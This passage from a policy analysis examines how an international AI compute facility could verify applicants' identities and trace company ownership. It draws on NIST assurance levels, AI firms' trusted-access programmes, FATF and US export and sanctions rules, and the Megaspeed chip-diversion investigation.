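The workers used stolen documents, but the National Law Review reports that they also hired Americans as stand-ins and used AI to disguise their faces. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had used face-swapping software in video interviews. Its later advice, quoted in KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes*, was to ask the person to wave a hand in front of their face, since this can make generated video malfunction. Better video models will probably make that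 test useless.

A hired stand-in is harder to detect, because the passport is genuine and the face matches it. Even a meeting may not expose the stand-in. On 31 July 2026, agencies from 11 countries issued an alert about the North Korean workers. According to Pindrop, a company that sells fraud detection, the alert warned that stand-ins may take part in interviews or meet people in person.

The FBI advises employers to verify identity at the interview, at the start of the job and throughout it, and to check whether different applicants share contact details or résumé text. It also suggests keeping images from the interview to compare with later meetings, as KnowBe4 report, because one person may pass the interview and another do the work. A facility could ask users to repeat the face check at random log-ins. It could also have someone from the applicant's field conduct the interview and call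 back a few months later to ask how the project is going. A stand-in would then have to stay available for a year and keep up with the research, which costs more than hiring someone for a single interview.

### An assurance level for each tier

Governments grade identity checks by how much confidence they give. The European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification has low, substantial and high levels. NIST calls its three grades identity assurance levels (IALs). Its definitions are useful here because they list the attacks each level should resist.

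At IAL1, the checker validates the applicant's details against reliable records and checks that they belong to the applicant. NIST designed this level to limit mass automated sign-ups and to protect against the use of invented identities and leaked personal data. IAL2 requires more evidence and a stricter comparison between the person and the documents, and is meant to resist basic forgery and the use of stolen documents. Checks at both levels can take place entirely online. IAL3 requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant at a site the checker controls and to record a fingerprint, face image or other biometric. It is meant to resist advanced forgery and theft.

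Matching the three levels to the facility's light, standard and enhanced tiers would let applicants open light accounts with only IAL1, which looks too weak for the full light allowance of 10²² operations a year. If someone opened light accounts with 80 stolen identities, as many as in the April case, they could perform 8 × 10²³ operations a year, four-fifths of the threshold for the training ban in Scher and colleagues' plan. The facility could instead require IAL2 for the light tier and keep IAL1 for a small starter allowance within it. If that allowance were a tenth of the light one, the same 80 identities would allow only 8 × 10²² operations a year. The scheme below is an inference from NIST's definitions.

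| Tier | Level | How the check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Starter, up to 10²¹ operations a year (about 700 H100-hours) | IAL1 | Online and automated |
| Light | IAL2 | Online and automated, with an officer if it fails |
| Standard | IAL2 | Online, with an officer on live video |
| Enhanced | IAL3 | In person, for the signatory and every user |

A student who wants eight chips for a weekend would fit within the starter allowance. A team of twelve in Nairobi that needs the enhanced tier wouldn't have to fly anywhere for its identity checks, because the facility could set up rooms at partner universities in member states. NIST's definition of an on-site session allows the agent to appear through a kiosk, provided the checker controls the place and the equipment.

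### Confirming that a firm is the one applying

A company can't show its face, so the officer relies on public records and on the people who act for it.

| What the firm gives | Who confirms it | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Registered name, number and legal form | The official register, from which the officer orders the extract | A change of name, a dissolved company, or someone borrowing a real company's name |
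| Directors | The same register, plus identity checks on those who sign | A resignation not yet filed, or a person claiming a post they don't hold |
| Registered and working addresses | The register, tax records, and a letter or visit | A recent move, or an office where nobody has heard of the firm |
| Tax number or legal-entity identifier | The tax authority, or the public database of identifiers | A typing error, or a number that belongs to another company |
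| The signatory's authority | A board resolution or power of attorney, which a director confirms separately | An employee acting without permission, or an impostor |

A legal-entity identifier is a 20-character code that companies use in financial transactions. It is useful to an international facility because anyone can look it up for free, whatever country the company is in.

The last row of the table deserves the most effort, because an impostor can make every other row match. Anyone can buy a register extract for a respectable engineering company and copy its tax number from an invoice, but an impostor has no connection to the company. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals fuller access to the company's models, asks organisations to apply from an account with their own email domain where they have one. This shows that the applicant controls a mailbox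 at the organisation, but a junior employee or an intruder might control one too. The officer should therefore telephone the company on a number from an independent source and ask a director whether it has applied.

New companies are hard to verify because they have few records to compare. Under Anthropic's programme, a small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for the middle tier of access if it has been registered for at least a year and has public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or work document. The facility could accept similar evidence of real work from a start-up, but a strict one-year rule would exclude many legitimate ones. After confirming that the company exists and really made the application, the officer still has to identify its beneficial owners through a separate enquiry.

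### Universities and their project teams

A university's legal status is usually the easiest part to confirm. The officer looks up its charter, founding law or entry in the education ministry's list. If the name on the form doesn't match the record, this is often because the institute is legally separate from the university. It may be a foundation or a professor's spin-off company. A spin-off has to apply as a firm.

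The next person to identify is the official who can make commitments on the university's behalf, generally someone in its research office or senior management. A professor often cannot do this, even one who leads a famous laboratory. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form for organisations that want to use its models for biological work, requires a signatory whose identity, affiliation and authority can be verified. The signatory must declare that the organisation has given all its internal approvals, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must also name someone to oversee access and respond to insider threats, and promise to tell OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

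A facility could use nearly all of this, but it would also need the names of everyone who will log in. The university confirms each person's position from its staff or student records, and each person goes through the identity check for their tier. A university email address isn't enough, since some universities let former students keep theirs. If one team member doesn't appear in the records, she may be a visiting fellow employed by another institution, which should then confirm her position. The facility considers later in the file whether her nationality or employer matters.

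### How AI companies check users of restricted models

AI companies began running checks like these in 2025, when they decided that some of their models were too capable to offer in full to everyone. Their programmes are the closest working precedent for the facility's identity desk.

OpenAI began its identity checks with organisations that use its models through software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the first version required a government identity document, and that each document could verify only one organisation. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for an organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number, official business documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may check this information against business or tax records.

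In February 2026 OpenAI added a cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, and in April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria such as identity checks, so that the company doesn't decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them.

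To make accounts harder to share or steal, OpenAI also requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret code nobody can copy. It gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. A facility should probably require these keys too. Users could still hand their key to a colleague, but they couldn't log in while the colleague had it, and they couldn't sell the same log-in to several people.

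Anthropic's programme ties the amount of evidence to the level of access, and since October 2026 it has had three tiers. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, which is for defensive work. They must provide an identity document, a description of their work and possibly a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 users, and the highest is for those that test critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand has slowed those reviews. It sets no target for the highest tier, where it reviews each applicant with the US government. An international facility couldn't give one member government that role without the other members' consent.

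Anthropic prefers evidence that its staff can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. If applicants qualify for a lower tier, it also gives them access to that tier while it reviews the rest of their application. Both practices would suit the facility.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the extra information won't prevent all misuse and has to work alongside other safeguards. The verification process can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own, withdrew Daybreak access from the individual accounts affected and told their owners to apply again, with no promise of approval. They could still use ChatGPT. At the facility, the same kind of fault might stop a three-month computation, so staff would need a way to repeat checks without first suspending everyone affected.

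### Applicants without accepted papers

The companies' rules exclude some honest people. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired documents, photocopies and student cards. They also refuse digital driving licences, although NIST accepts those as identity evidence. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company can make no exceptions to its identity check. A refugee whose passport has expired and whose government won't renew it has no obvious way to pass the check.

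People with valid documents can also fail identity checks. In the forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport in English. This is only one user's report, but a facility with applicants from a hundred countries would have to handle documents in different scripts every day.

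Anthropic's written policy is more forgiving than OpenAI's. *Identity verification on Claude* offers several attempts and then a form that reaches Anthropic's staff, whereas OpenAI doesn't override results manually or explain individual decisions. Explanations could help thieves correct a stolen record, so NIST requires checkers to keep failed applicants from learning which of their details were right. The facility could instead explain a mismatch in a live session, once an officer has seen the applicant and the original document.

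NIST provides for people who lack the usual evidence. A trained "trusted referee" can decide such cases individually, a checker can choose to accept expired documents, and an "applicant reference" can vouch for who somebody is. For the refugee, a university could confirm that she has worked there for three years and that she is the person on the video call. However, a dishonest or careless official could vouch for anyone. NIST requires each route to give comparable assurance overall, and the facility could also reduce the allotment of a university that vouches falsely.

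Vouching by institutions does little for independent researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so a capable biologist working alone can't apply. A facility that is the only lawful source of compute would need another way to admit such people, perhaps by letting two verified researchers vouch for a third, who would begin on the starter allowance. A verified colleague could also run an independent researcher's job and pass on only the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which people receive security fixes from a model that they can't instruct directly.

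Identity checks raise a privacy objection for every applicant. When Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum it needs. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example in an appeal, but don't copy them. The facility's records would be even more sensitive, because a member government might want to know which of its scientists had applied. The facility could delete each passport image and keep a record that the passport passed on a certain date. It would still need one picture of each applicant's face for later comparisons, which an independent body could hold.

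Digital credentials could further reduce the personal data the facility collects. A university or government would sign separate statements about a person, such as "employed as a researcher" or "citizen of a member state". The applicant would show the facility only the statement it needs, and the facility would check the signature without learning the person's name or date of birth. *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that NIST, Congress and the Treasury are moving towards cryptographic identity because AI fraud and data breaches have shown the limits of checking documents.

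A credential without a name might let the same person open ten accounts. Some designs solve this by giving each person a fixed pseudonym at each service, so that the facility can recognise a second application. But officers can't check a pseudonym against a list of restricted parties or ask a university about it. Anonymous credentials would therefore suit the starter allowance, and anyone who wanted more would have to give a name.

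Applicants for larger amounts of compute could avoid sending their passport to another organisation if the facility accepted a certificate of identity from their bank. Kimery (2026), in *SOLO pilots reusable identity verification across US banks*, describes a trial in which institutions use a standard certificate to share their customer checks with one another. However, any mistake by the bank would also affect the facility. If a thief had fooled the bank, the certificate would still be genuine, and the facility would have no identity document of its own to examine.

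## Tracing who owns and controls a firm

Even when a company is genuine and its director is authorized to sign, the director may take orders from someone the application doesn't name. The officer traces ownership to find that person.

Many countries take their definition of a beneficial owner from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under that definition, a person can qualify either by owning enough of the company or by controlling it in some other way. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* explains Recommendation 24, the standard on company ownership.

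### Drawing the chain

The officer starts with the applicant's own list of shareholders. FATF expects every company to keep one that shows the number and class of shares each holder has and their voting rights. The officer compares the list with the official register, does the same for every shareholder that is itself a company, and draws a diagram of the chain along the way. The officer labels each line in the diagram with a percentage, a date and the source document. For the battery company, the diagram would show a foreign holding company with 80 percent and, say, the founder with 20. If two people each own half of the holding company, each indirectly owns 40 percent of the applicant.

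The diagram should include small holdings too, because a company with only six shareholders can have nobody above a 20 percent threshold. The officer therefore adds up the holdings of people who may be acting together. Suppose five shareholders hold 20 percent each, and three of them are a man, his wife and a company he runs. None of the three reaches 25 percent alone, but together they hold 60 percent. Marriage doesn't prove that two people vote the same way, so the officer should record both the separate and combined holdings and look for better evidence, such as a shareholders' agreement or a single bank account that paid for all the shares.

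### Control without shares

A shareholder's share of the votes doesn't always match their share of the company. A founder who owns 10 percent of the shares has 53 percent of the votes if each of those shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one. The officer would find these voting rights in the company's articles. Such arrangements are usually innocent, and FATF notes that reforms in the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong have made them more common.

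Under the FATF guidance, the power to appoint most of a company's senior managers may also amount to control, but the right to appoint one representative isn't enough by itself. This distinction is sensible for start-ups. Their investors often ask for a board seat, so a facility that treated every seat as control would flag a large share of the young companies that apply.

A loan that the lender can convert into shares may give the lender control of a firm, though an ordinary bank loan rarely does. Suppose a company with 1,000 shares borrows from an investor who may convert the debt into 1,500 new ones. The managers know that the investor could take 60 percent of the company at any time, so the investor may have influence over them before owning any shares. The share register does not show this right to convert, so the officer has to ask for the loan agreement.

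Contracts can also give an outsider control over a firm. A small company that earns all its money from one customer may do whatever that customer wants, especially if the contract lets the customer veto other projects. The officer should ask about any customer or lender whose withdrawal would put the company out of business.

Control through relatives and friends is the hardest to find. FATF concedes that routine collection of ownership data will seldom reveal it. According to its guidance, one clue is that someone uses or benefits from a company's assets without owning any of the company. An applicant's assets would include the models it trains at the facility. If the founder's brother has no shares but his own firm receives every model, the officer has a good reason to ask who really runs the company. The officer could also ask who can dismiss the director, who approves the budget and who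 must consent to a sale of the business, then check the director's answers against board minutes.

Some applicants have no shares. A foundation has no owners, so the officer asks who can appoint or remove its board members, veto its spending or wind it up. Similar questions work for partnerships. According to FATF, firms that set up companies for clients have marketed some companies without shares as a way to get around ownership disclosure. If an application form asked only for ownership percentages, these companies could truthfully leave that section blank and still pass.

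### Where the chain ends

Each line of the diagram should end at a natural person or a state. FATF's definition of a beneficial owner covers only natural persons, but for this facility "the government of X" is a more useful entry than the name of a minister who may soon leave office.

Sometimes nobody in the ownership chain owns or controls enough of the firm to count as a beneficial owner, as is often the case with large publicly traded companies. FATF's fallback is to record the senior managing official as the holder of that position. This doesn't make the official a beneficial owner, and the file has to make the distinction clear so that a hired chief executive isn't mistaken for the firm's owner.

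In other cases, the officer has to stop because they can't trace the ownership any further. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied the chip importer Megaspeed using corporate and trade records, but could conclude only that the company's web of ultimate owners "may have ties" to China (C4ADS 2026). A facility's staff would often have less time for each applicant than C4ADS had for Megaspeed.

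The officer should record what information is missing, how she tried to find it, and how much it could change the result. If a restricted party holds 20 percent of the applicant and the officer can't identify the owners of another 18 percent, the restricted party holds at most 38 percent. If it holds 35 percent, the same gap could bring it to 53 percent. Only the second case could cross a 50 percent threshold, so the officer can spend her time on that file. This calculation works only for share percentages, since the owner of an unidentified 2 percent could still have special voting rights.

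### The lines that existing rules draw

Rules against money laundering set a low ownership threshold because they are meant to identify owners, not to punish them. FATF lets each country choose its threshold, up to a maximum of 25 percent, and countries can set a lower one where the risk is higher. People who control the company by other means count whatever their stake. Five equal shareholders would all fall below a 25 percent threshold, but it would take eleven to fall below 10 percent. The facility could therefore ask applicants to identify owners of 25 percent or more in the standard tier and 10 percent or more in the enhanced tier, although the lower threshold would mean much more paperwork for a start-up with many small investors.

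US sanctions use a higher ownership threshold because a company that meets it is blocked, which stops Americans from doing business with it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. Control without ownership doesn't trigger the rule.

US export controls had no ownership threshold until September 2025. Restrictions on a company on the Entity List covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed them too. If BIS listed a subsidiary, the company could form a new one, which BIS then had to find and add through another rule. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed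 parties together own 50 percent or more. It also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users and by certain sanctioned persons.

Under the rule, the exporter must find out who owns the customer and is liable for a mistake even if it acted in good faith. If the exporter knows that a listed party owns part of the customer but can't determine how much, it must resolve the question, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. The application must explain what the exporter did to find the percentage and why that failed. A facility could require almost the same explanation in its own files.

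BIS suspended the rule six weeks after issuing it. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the suspension as one of several concessions in trade negotiations between the United States and China, although it applied to all countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Until then the old standard applies, and the Entity List does not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS names it. A facility would do better to write its own admission rules, because rules tied to the American ones would have tightened and loosened within two months over a trade dispute.

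Anthropic adopted an ownership test at about the same time. It already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, but found that groups from those countries were using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the new terms exclude any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Like the ultimate-parent test in BIS's remote-access rule, the test depends on where the owner is based and needs no list of names. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, so a subsidiary in Singapore could be as exposed as its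 parent.

| Rule | Whose stake counts | Line | Control without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering rules based on FATF's standard | Any natural person | 25% at most | Counts |
| US sanctions | Blocked persons, added together | 50% or more | Doesn't count |
| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Listed parties, added together | 50% or more | Calls for further enquiry |
| Anthropic's 2025 restriction | Companies from unsupported regions | More than 50% | Part of the stated aim, but the line is a percentage |

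Whether a rule applies at "50 percent or more" or "more than 50 percent" ownership determines whether it covers evenly split joint ventures. If a Chinese and a French company each own half of a laboratory, the Chinese company's half triggers an American-style rule, provided that company is on the relevant list, but it doesn't trigger Anthropic's.

### A worked example

Suppose L, an investment fund on the facility's restricted list, owns 15 percent of an applicant directly. L also owns 45 percent of a holding company, B, and a wholly owned subsidiary of L owns another 10 percent of B. B owns 60 percent of the applicant. Unrelated investors own the rest of both companies.

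One way to measure L's stake is to multiply the percentages along each path and add the results:

15% + (45% + 10%) × 60% = 15% + 33% = 48%.

L is then just below a 50 percent line. The other way is to treat majority control as passing down each link. L and its subsidiary have 55 percent of B, so all of B's 60 percent counts as L's:

15% + 60% = 75%.

L would receive 48 percent of the applicant's profits if the applicant and B paid out all their profits. But L can normally control 75 percent of the votes in the applicant, because its 55 percent of B lets it choose B's directors, who decide how to vote B's entire stake. B's other shareholders may be unable to stop them. The facility is concerned with who can direct the applicant's computing, so 75 percent is the more informative number.

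Under US sanctions and the Affiliates Rule, a company is restricted if restricted parties own at least half of it, and the same test then applies to the companies it owns. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of Company C, so C is restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, although the two listed companies' combined indirect stake in D is only 25 percent. D is also subject to the stricter of the two listed companies' licence terms, even if those terms come from the company that owns only 15 percent of C.

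The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, instead multiplies the stakes along each ownership path and adds the results to see whether a person reaches 25 percent. It also has a separate test for control, which follows majorities down the chain. Anthropic's phrase "directly or indirectly" could fit either method. If L were a Shanghai company, whether the applicant kept its access to Anthropic's models would depend on the method used.

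The 25 percent threshold applies to natural persons, not to companies such as L, which holds 48 percent of the applicant. If three unrelated people each own a third of L, each indirectly owns 16 percent of the applicant, and a search for individual owners of 25 percent finds nobody. The officer has to compare every company in the diagram, including intermediate ones, with the restricted-party list. If L were on the US Entity List today, that listing wouldn't restrict the applicant, because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule.

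Passing control down is not always stricter. In the table, B always holds 60 percent of the applicant, while L's holdings vary.

| L's holdings | Multiplied | Majority passed down |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of B, 15% of the applicant | 48% | 75% |
| 49% of B, 15% of the applicant | 44.4% | 15% |
| 49% of B, 40% of the applicant | 69.4% | 40% |

In the second row, L has sold 6 percent of B. It no longer has a majority there, so none of B's stake counts as L's, and L's total falls from 75 to 15 percent. L may still have almost as much control over B as before, because 49 percent usually wins a vote if the other shareholders are scattered. In the third row, L is above the threshold by multiplication and below it by the American method. The facility should calculate both figures and act on the higher one. This takes the officer a minute once the diagram exists, and L would have to satisfy both tests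 instead of choosing the easier one.

### How far to trust ownership records

Even a careful ownership calculation will be wrong if the register it relies on is false. FATF warns that some company registries are passive, meaning that they store whatever companies file without checking it, and that many countries don't reliably keep the information up to date. The FATF system also grades countries on Recommendation 24, from compliant to non-compliant, and separately on how well their arrangements work in practice. An officer could use the grades to decide how much extra evidence to ask for. But a grade describes a whole country's system, so it is weak evidence about one company's record, and many grades date from before March 2022, when FATF made the standard tougher.

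In FATF's experience of evaluating countries, several sources work better than one, so its revised standard calls for both the company's own records and a public register or equivalent, with other sources as needed. Banks and stock exchanges may hold useful information. The officer should find out where each source got its data, because a commercial database that copied the register will agree with it even if the register is wrong.

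The United States built a national ownership register and then abandoned most of it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, over President Trump's veto, to stop people from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change spares millions of law-abiding owners a burden without compromising national security, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons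 had already filed.

Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners, unless another exemption applies. A foreign investor can avoid this by forming a new American company. An officer vetting a Delaware company would therefore have no federal register of owners to check, even if every shareholder lived abroad. The facility may have lost little in practice, since the register was never public and foreign bodies would have needed American help to consult it.

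Under a 2016 rule, American banks must still identify and verify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account, along with one person who has significant responsibility for running it. Banks used to repeat this for every new account. FinCEN relaxed the requirement in February 2026, and banks now have to check a customer's owners once and update the information only when risk or new facts warrant it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). FinCEN proposed on 17 November to make this change permanent, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed the greater flexibility to concentrate on serious threats.

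WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change, arguing that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value and irritates customers. That is reasonable for a bank, which sees its customers' payments and may notice when something changes. But a facility that accepted a bank's certificate could be relying on ownership data from when the account opened, perhaps six years earlier. The facility should ask the bank when it last checked the data. It could also require the applicant to report any change of owner and to confirm before each new allotment that its ownership is the same, which takes an honest company very little time.

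The same proposal would confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale calls this part more politically controversial and warns that later administrations may examine how banks used it. The facility does not need this data, so it should ask banks only for owners' names and ownership percentages.

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened national ownership registers to everyone, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers to the public. A directive adopted in 2024 gives access to people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, such as journalists and civil-society groups, and requires more checking of what companies file. A facility that allocates compute might not qualify, because its purpose isn't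 to fight money laundering. If EU countries were members, its founding treaty could give the facility's officers access.

Ownership chains that cross borders are harder to trace because each country's register covers only its own part. FATF describes a company registered in one country, set up by an agent in a second, with a stand-in director from a third and a corporate owner from a fourth. The facility has an advantage over a police force because the applicant wants access. The officer can refuse to proceed until the applicant provides certified shareholder lists, from the agents who keep them, for every company in the chain.

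Refusing every applicant with an owner in a secretive jurisdiction would be much too broad. Investment funds often register in places like the Cayman Islands for tax reasons, and a start-up may have no power to make a small investor disclose its own backers. The officer could accept a written statement from the fund's manager for stakes that couldn't exceed the ownership threshold even in the worst case. But the facility should turn down an applicant whose majority owner won't say who they are.

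### Percentages or judgement

The best argument for a fixed percentage is that people who distrust one another can apply it together. An American and a Chinese officer may never agree on whether a Shenzhen investor "really" controls a company, but they can agree that a 30 percent stake is below a 50 percent threshold. Applicants can work out the answer before they apply, and a member state can't use a vague suspicion to keep out a rival's companies. A familiar threshold also takes less work to adopt. BIS chose 50 percent partly because exporters already used it for sanctions, and expected the main change to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year.

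A listed company can avoid the rule by owning only 49 percent of a firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have expected this. It kept the power to list firms below the threshold individually, and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. It also made a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or shared board members with one, a "red flag" that requires more enquiry. The leading example of a bright-line rule therefore already depends on judgement in cases near the threshold.

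The case for judging control directly is that the facility needs to know who can direct a firm's computations. A founder with 10 percent of the shares but most of the votes can do so without owning half the firm, as can a lender who could take over at any time. Judging control directly can also help applicants. A fund on a restricted-party list might own 52 percent of a company under an agreement that gives it no votes and no board seat. Under the Affiliates Rule, such a company could ask BIS for an exemption, and BIS expected about 30 such requests a year from affiliates of Entity List companies.

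Judgement is slow, though, and two careful officers can disagree about the same file. Officers also lean towards refusal, because they are more likely to be blamed for admitting a disguised army contractor than for turning away a legitimate battery company. At a facility with no lawful competitor, that bias could do applicants serious harm.

A workable compromise would be to set the starting position by ownership percentage and require officers to justify any departure from it. If restricted parties hold 50 percent or more by either calculation, the facility treats the applicant as restricted unless the applicant shows that those parties can't direct it. A stake between 25 and 50 percent, or any sign of control without shares, leads to enhanced due diligence. In all other cases, the officer needs a specific reason to go further.

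FATF's definition of adequate information could be a useful check on these departures, because it requires both the identity of the beneficial owner and the means by which that person owns or controls the company. An officer who believes that a 12 percent shareholder runs the applicant would have to name the mechanism, such as a voting agreement, a loan or a brother on the board, and persuade a colleague from another member state. The applicant could then respond to a specific claim, for example by repaying the loan or producing board minutes showing that the brother was outvoted.

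## Recognising front companies and intermediaries

An accurate ownership diagram can still leave out the party that a front company serves. The shares are usually held by a nominee, a real person who owns them but takes instructions from someone else. The restricted party's stake is then zero by either method of calculation.

A hidden party that owns no shares in a company can still give it orders and collect the results through loans, contracts or staff. Suppose a retired schoolteacher owns all of a company that asks for 50,000 chip-hours. A foreign firm lends the company its entire budget, sends it two engineers and holds an option to buy the trained model for a dollar. The share register lists only the schoolteacher, so the vetting officer would have to ask for the loan, staffing and option agreements.

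Ownership rules give buyers a reason to hide who owns them. Commerce Department guidance of 31 May 2026 made clear that American firms need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. A subsidiary that openly names its Chinese parent therefore has a harder time buying these chips than a company whose owner has no obvious connection to China. A facility that asked applicants about their ultimate parent companies would create the same incentive.

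Three American investigations show what an officer might have found at the application stage and what was discovered only later. They concern chips rather than computing time, so applying their findings to a compute facility requires some inference.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that imported US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, puts this at about 136,000 chips. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese video-game group. Five months after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, the group sold it to an offshore company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 her company sold it to a Singaporean shell company.

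AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based on company filings, names Swiftdata as Megaspeed's current owner. Swiftdata was about a month old at the time of the sale. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies, and Swiftdata shares an address with one of them, the company secretary. The ownership chain in these filings ends in Singapore, so a test based on percentage ownership would find no Chinese stake.

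A vetting officer would find more to ask about in Megaspeed's accounts than in its share register. Its assets grew from US$33 million in 2023 to US$3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to US$294 million. Yet its cash-flow statement shows that it spent less than US$1 million on investment in 2024 and raised only US$10 million from financing in 2023. Megaspeed apparently didn't pay for most of those assets with money it had raised. Supplier credit, leases or advance payments from customers could explain the gap. All of these are legal, but each involves another party, and an officer could have asked who it was.

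The Straits Times visited Megaspeed's office and saw no signs of activity. At the sole director's home address, a relative said he didn't live there and was believed to be in China. Most of the businesses he had started since 1996 no longer existed. Business failures are common and prove little, but an officer would want to know whether any of those businesses had run a data centre.

An officer could have learned nearly all of this before admitting the company by reading its filings and sending someone to the office, but other facts needed an inspection. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS officials who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes a wider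 gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those running in its known data centres. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 136,000 chips would draw about 200 megawatts, so a buyer who meant to run them would have had electricity contracts to show.

The filings may also have pointed to the wrong person. AsiaOne reports that Huang stepped down as managing director in November 2023. When American and Singaporean officials checked the site in June 2025, they interviewed her as chief executive, according to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. Founders often sell a company and stay on to run it, so this may be innocent. But a vetting officer who spoke only to the registered director might never have met Huang.

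Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and the Justice Department now leads a criminal one, but their joint statement of 17 November 2026 announces no charges against the company. Singapore's police are investigating separately. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), so an officer who checked the list in 2025 would not have found the company's name. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place.

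BIS listed six other companies at the same time, including Swiftdata and a Singapore firm called Apex, which press reports describe as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Benzinga reports that Culper Research, a short seller, claims Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed. Culper profits if the share price of a company it criticises falls, so an officer should treat its claim as a reason to ask for loan agreements, not as a finding. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

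Megaspeed says that it cooperated with American inspections and has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show whether chips are missing, but not who has used the remaining ones over a network. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia's general position is that it follows export rules and can't see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). But Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden administration official, told The New York Times in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Megaspeed's ownership claims were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's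 executives hesitate.

### A realty company in Florida

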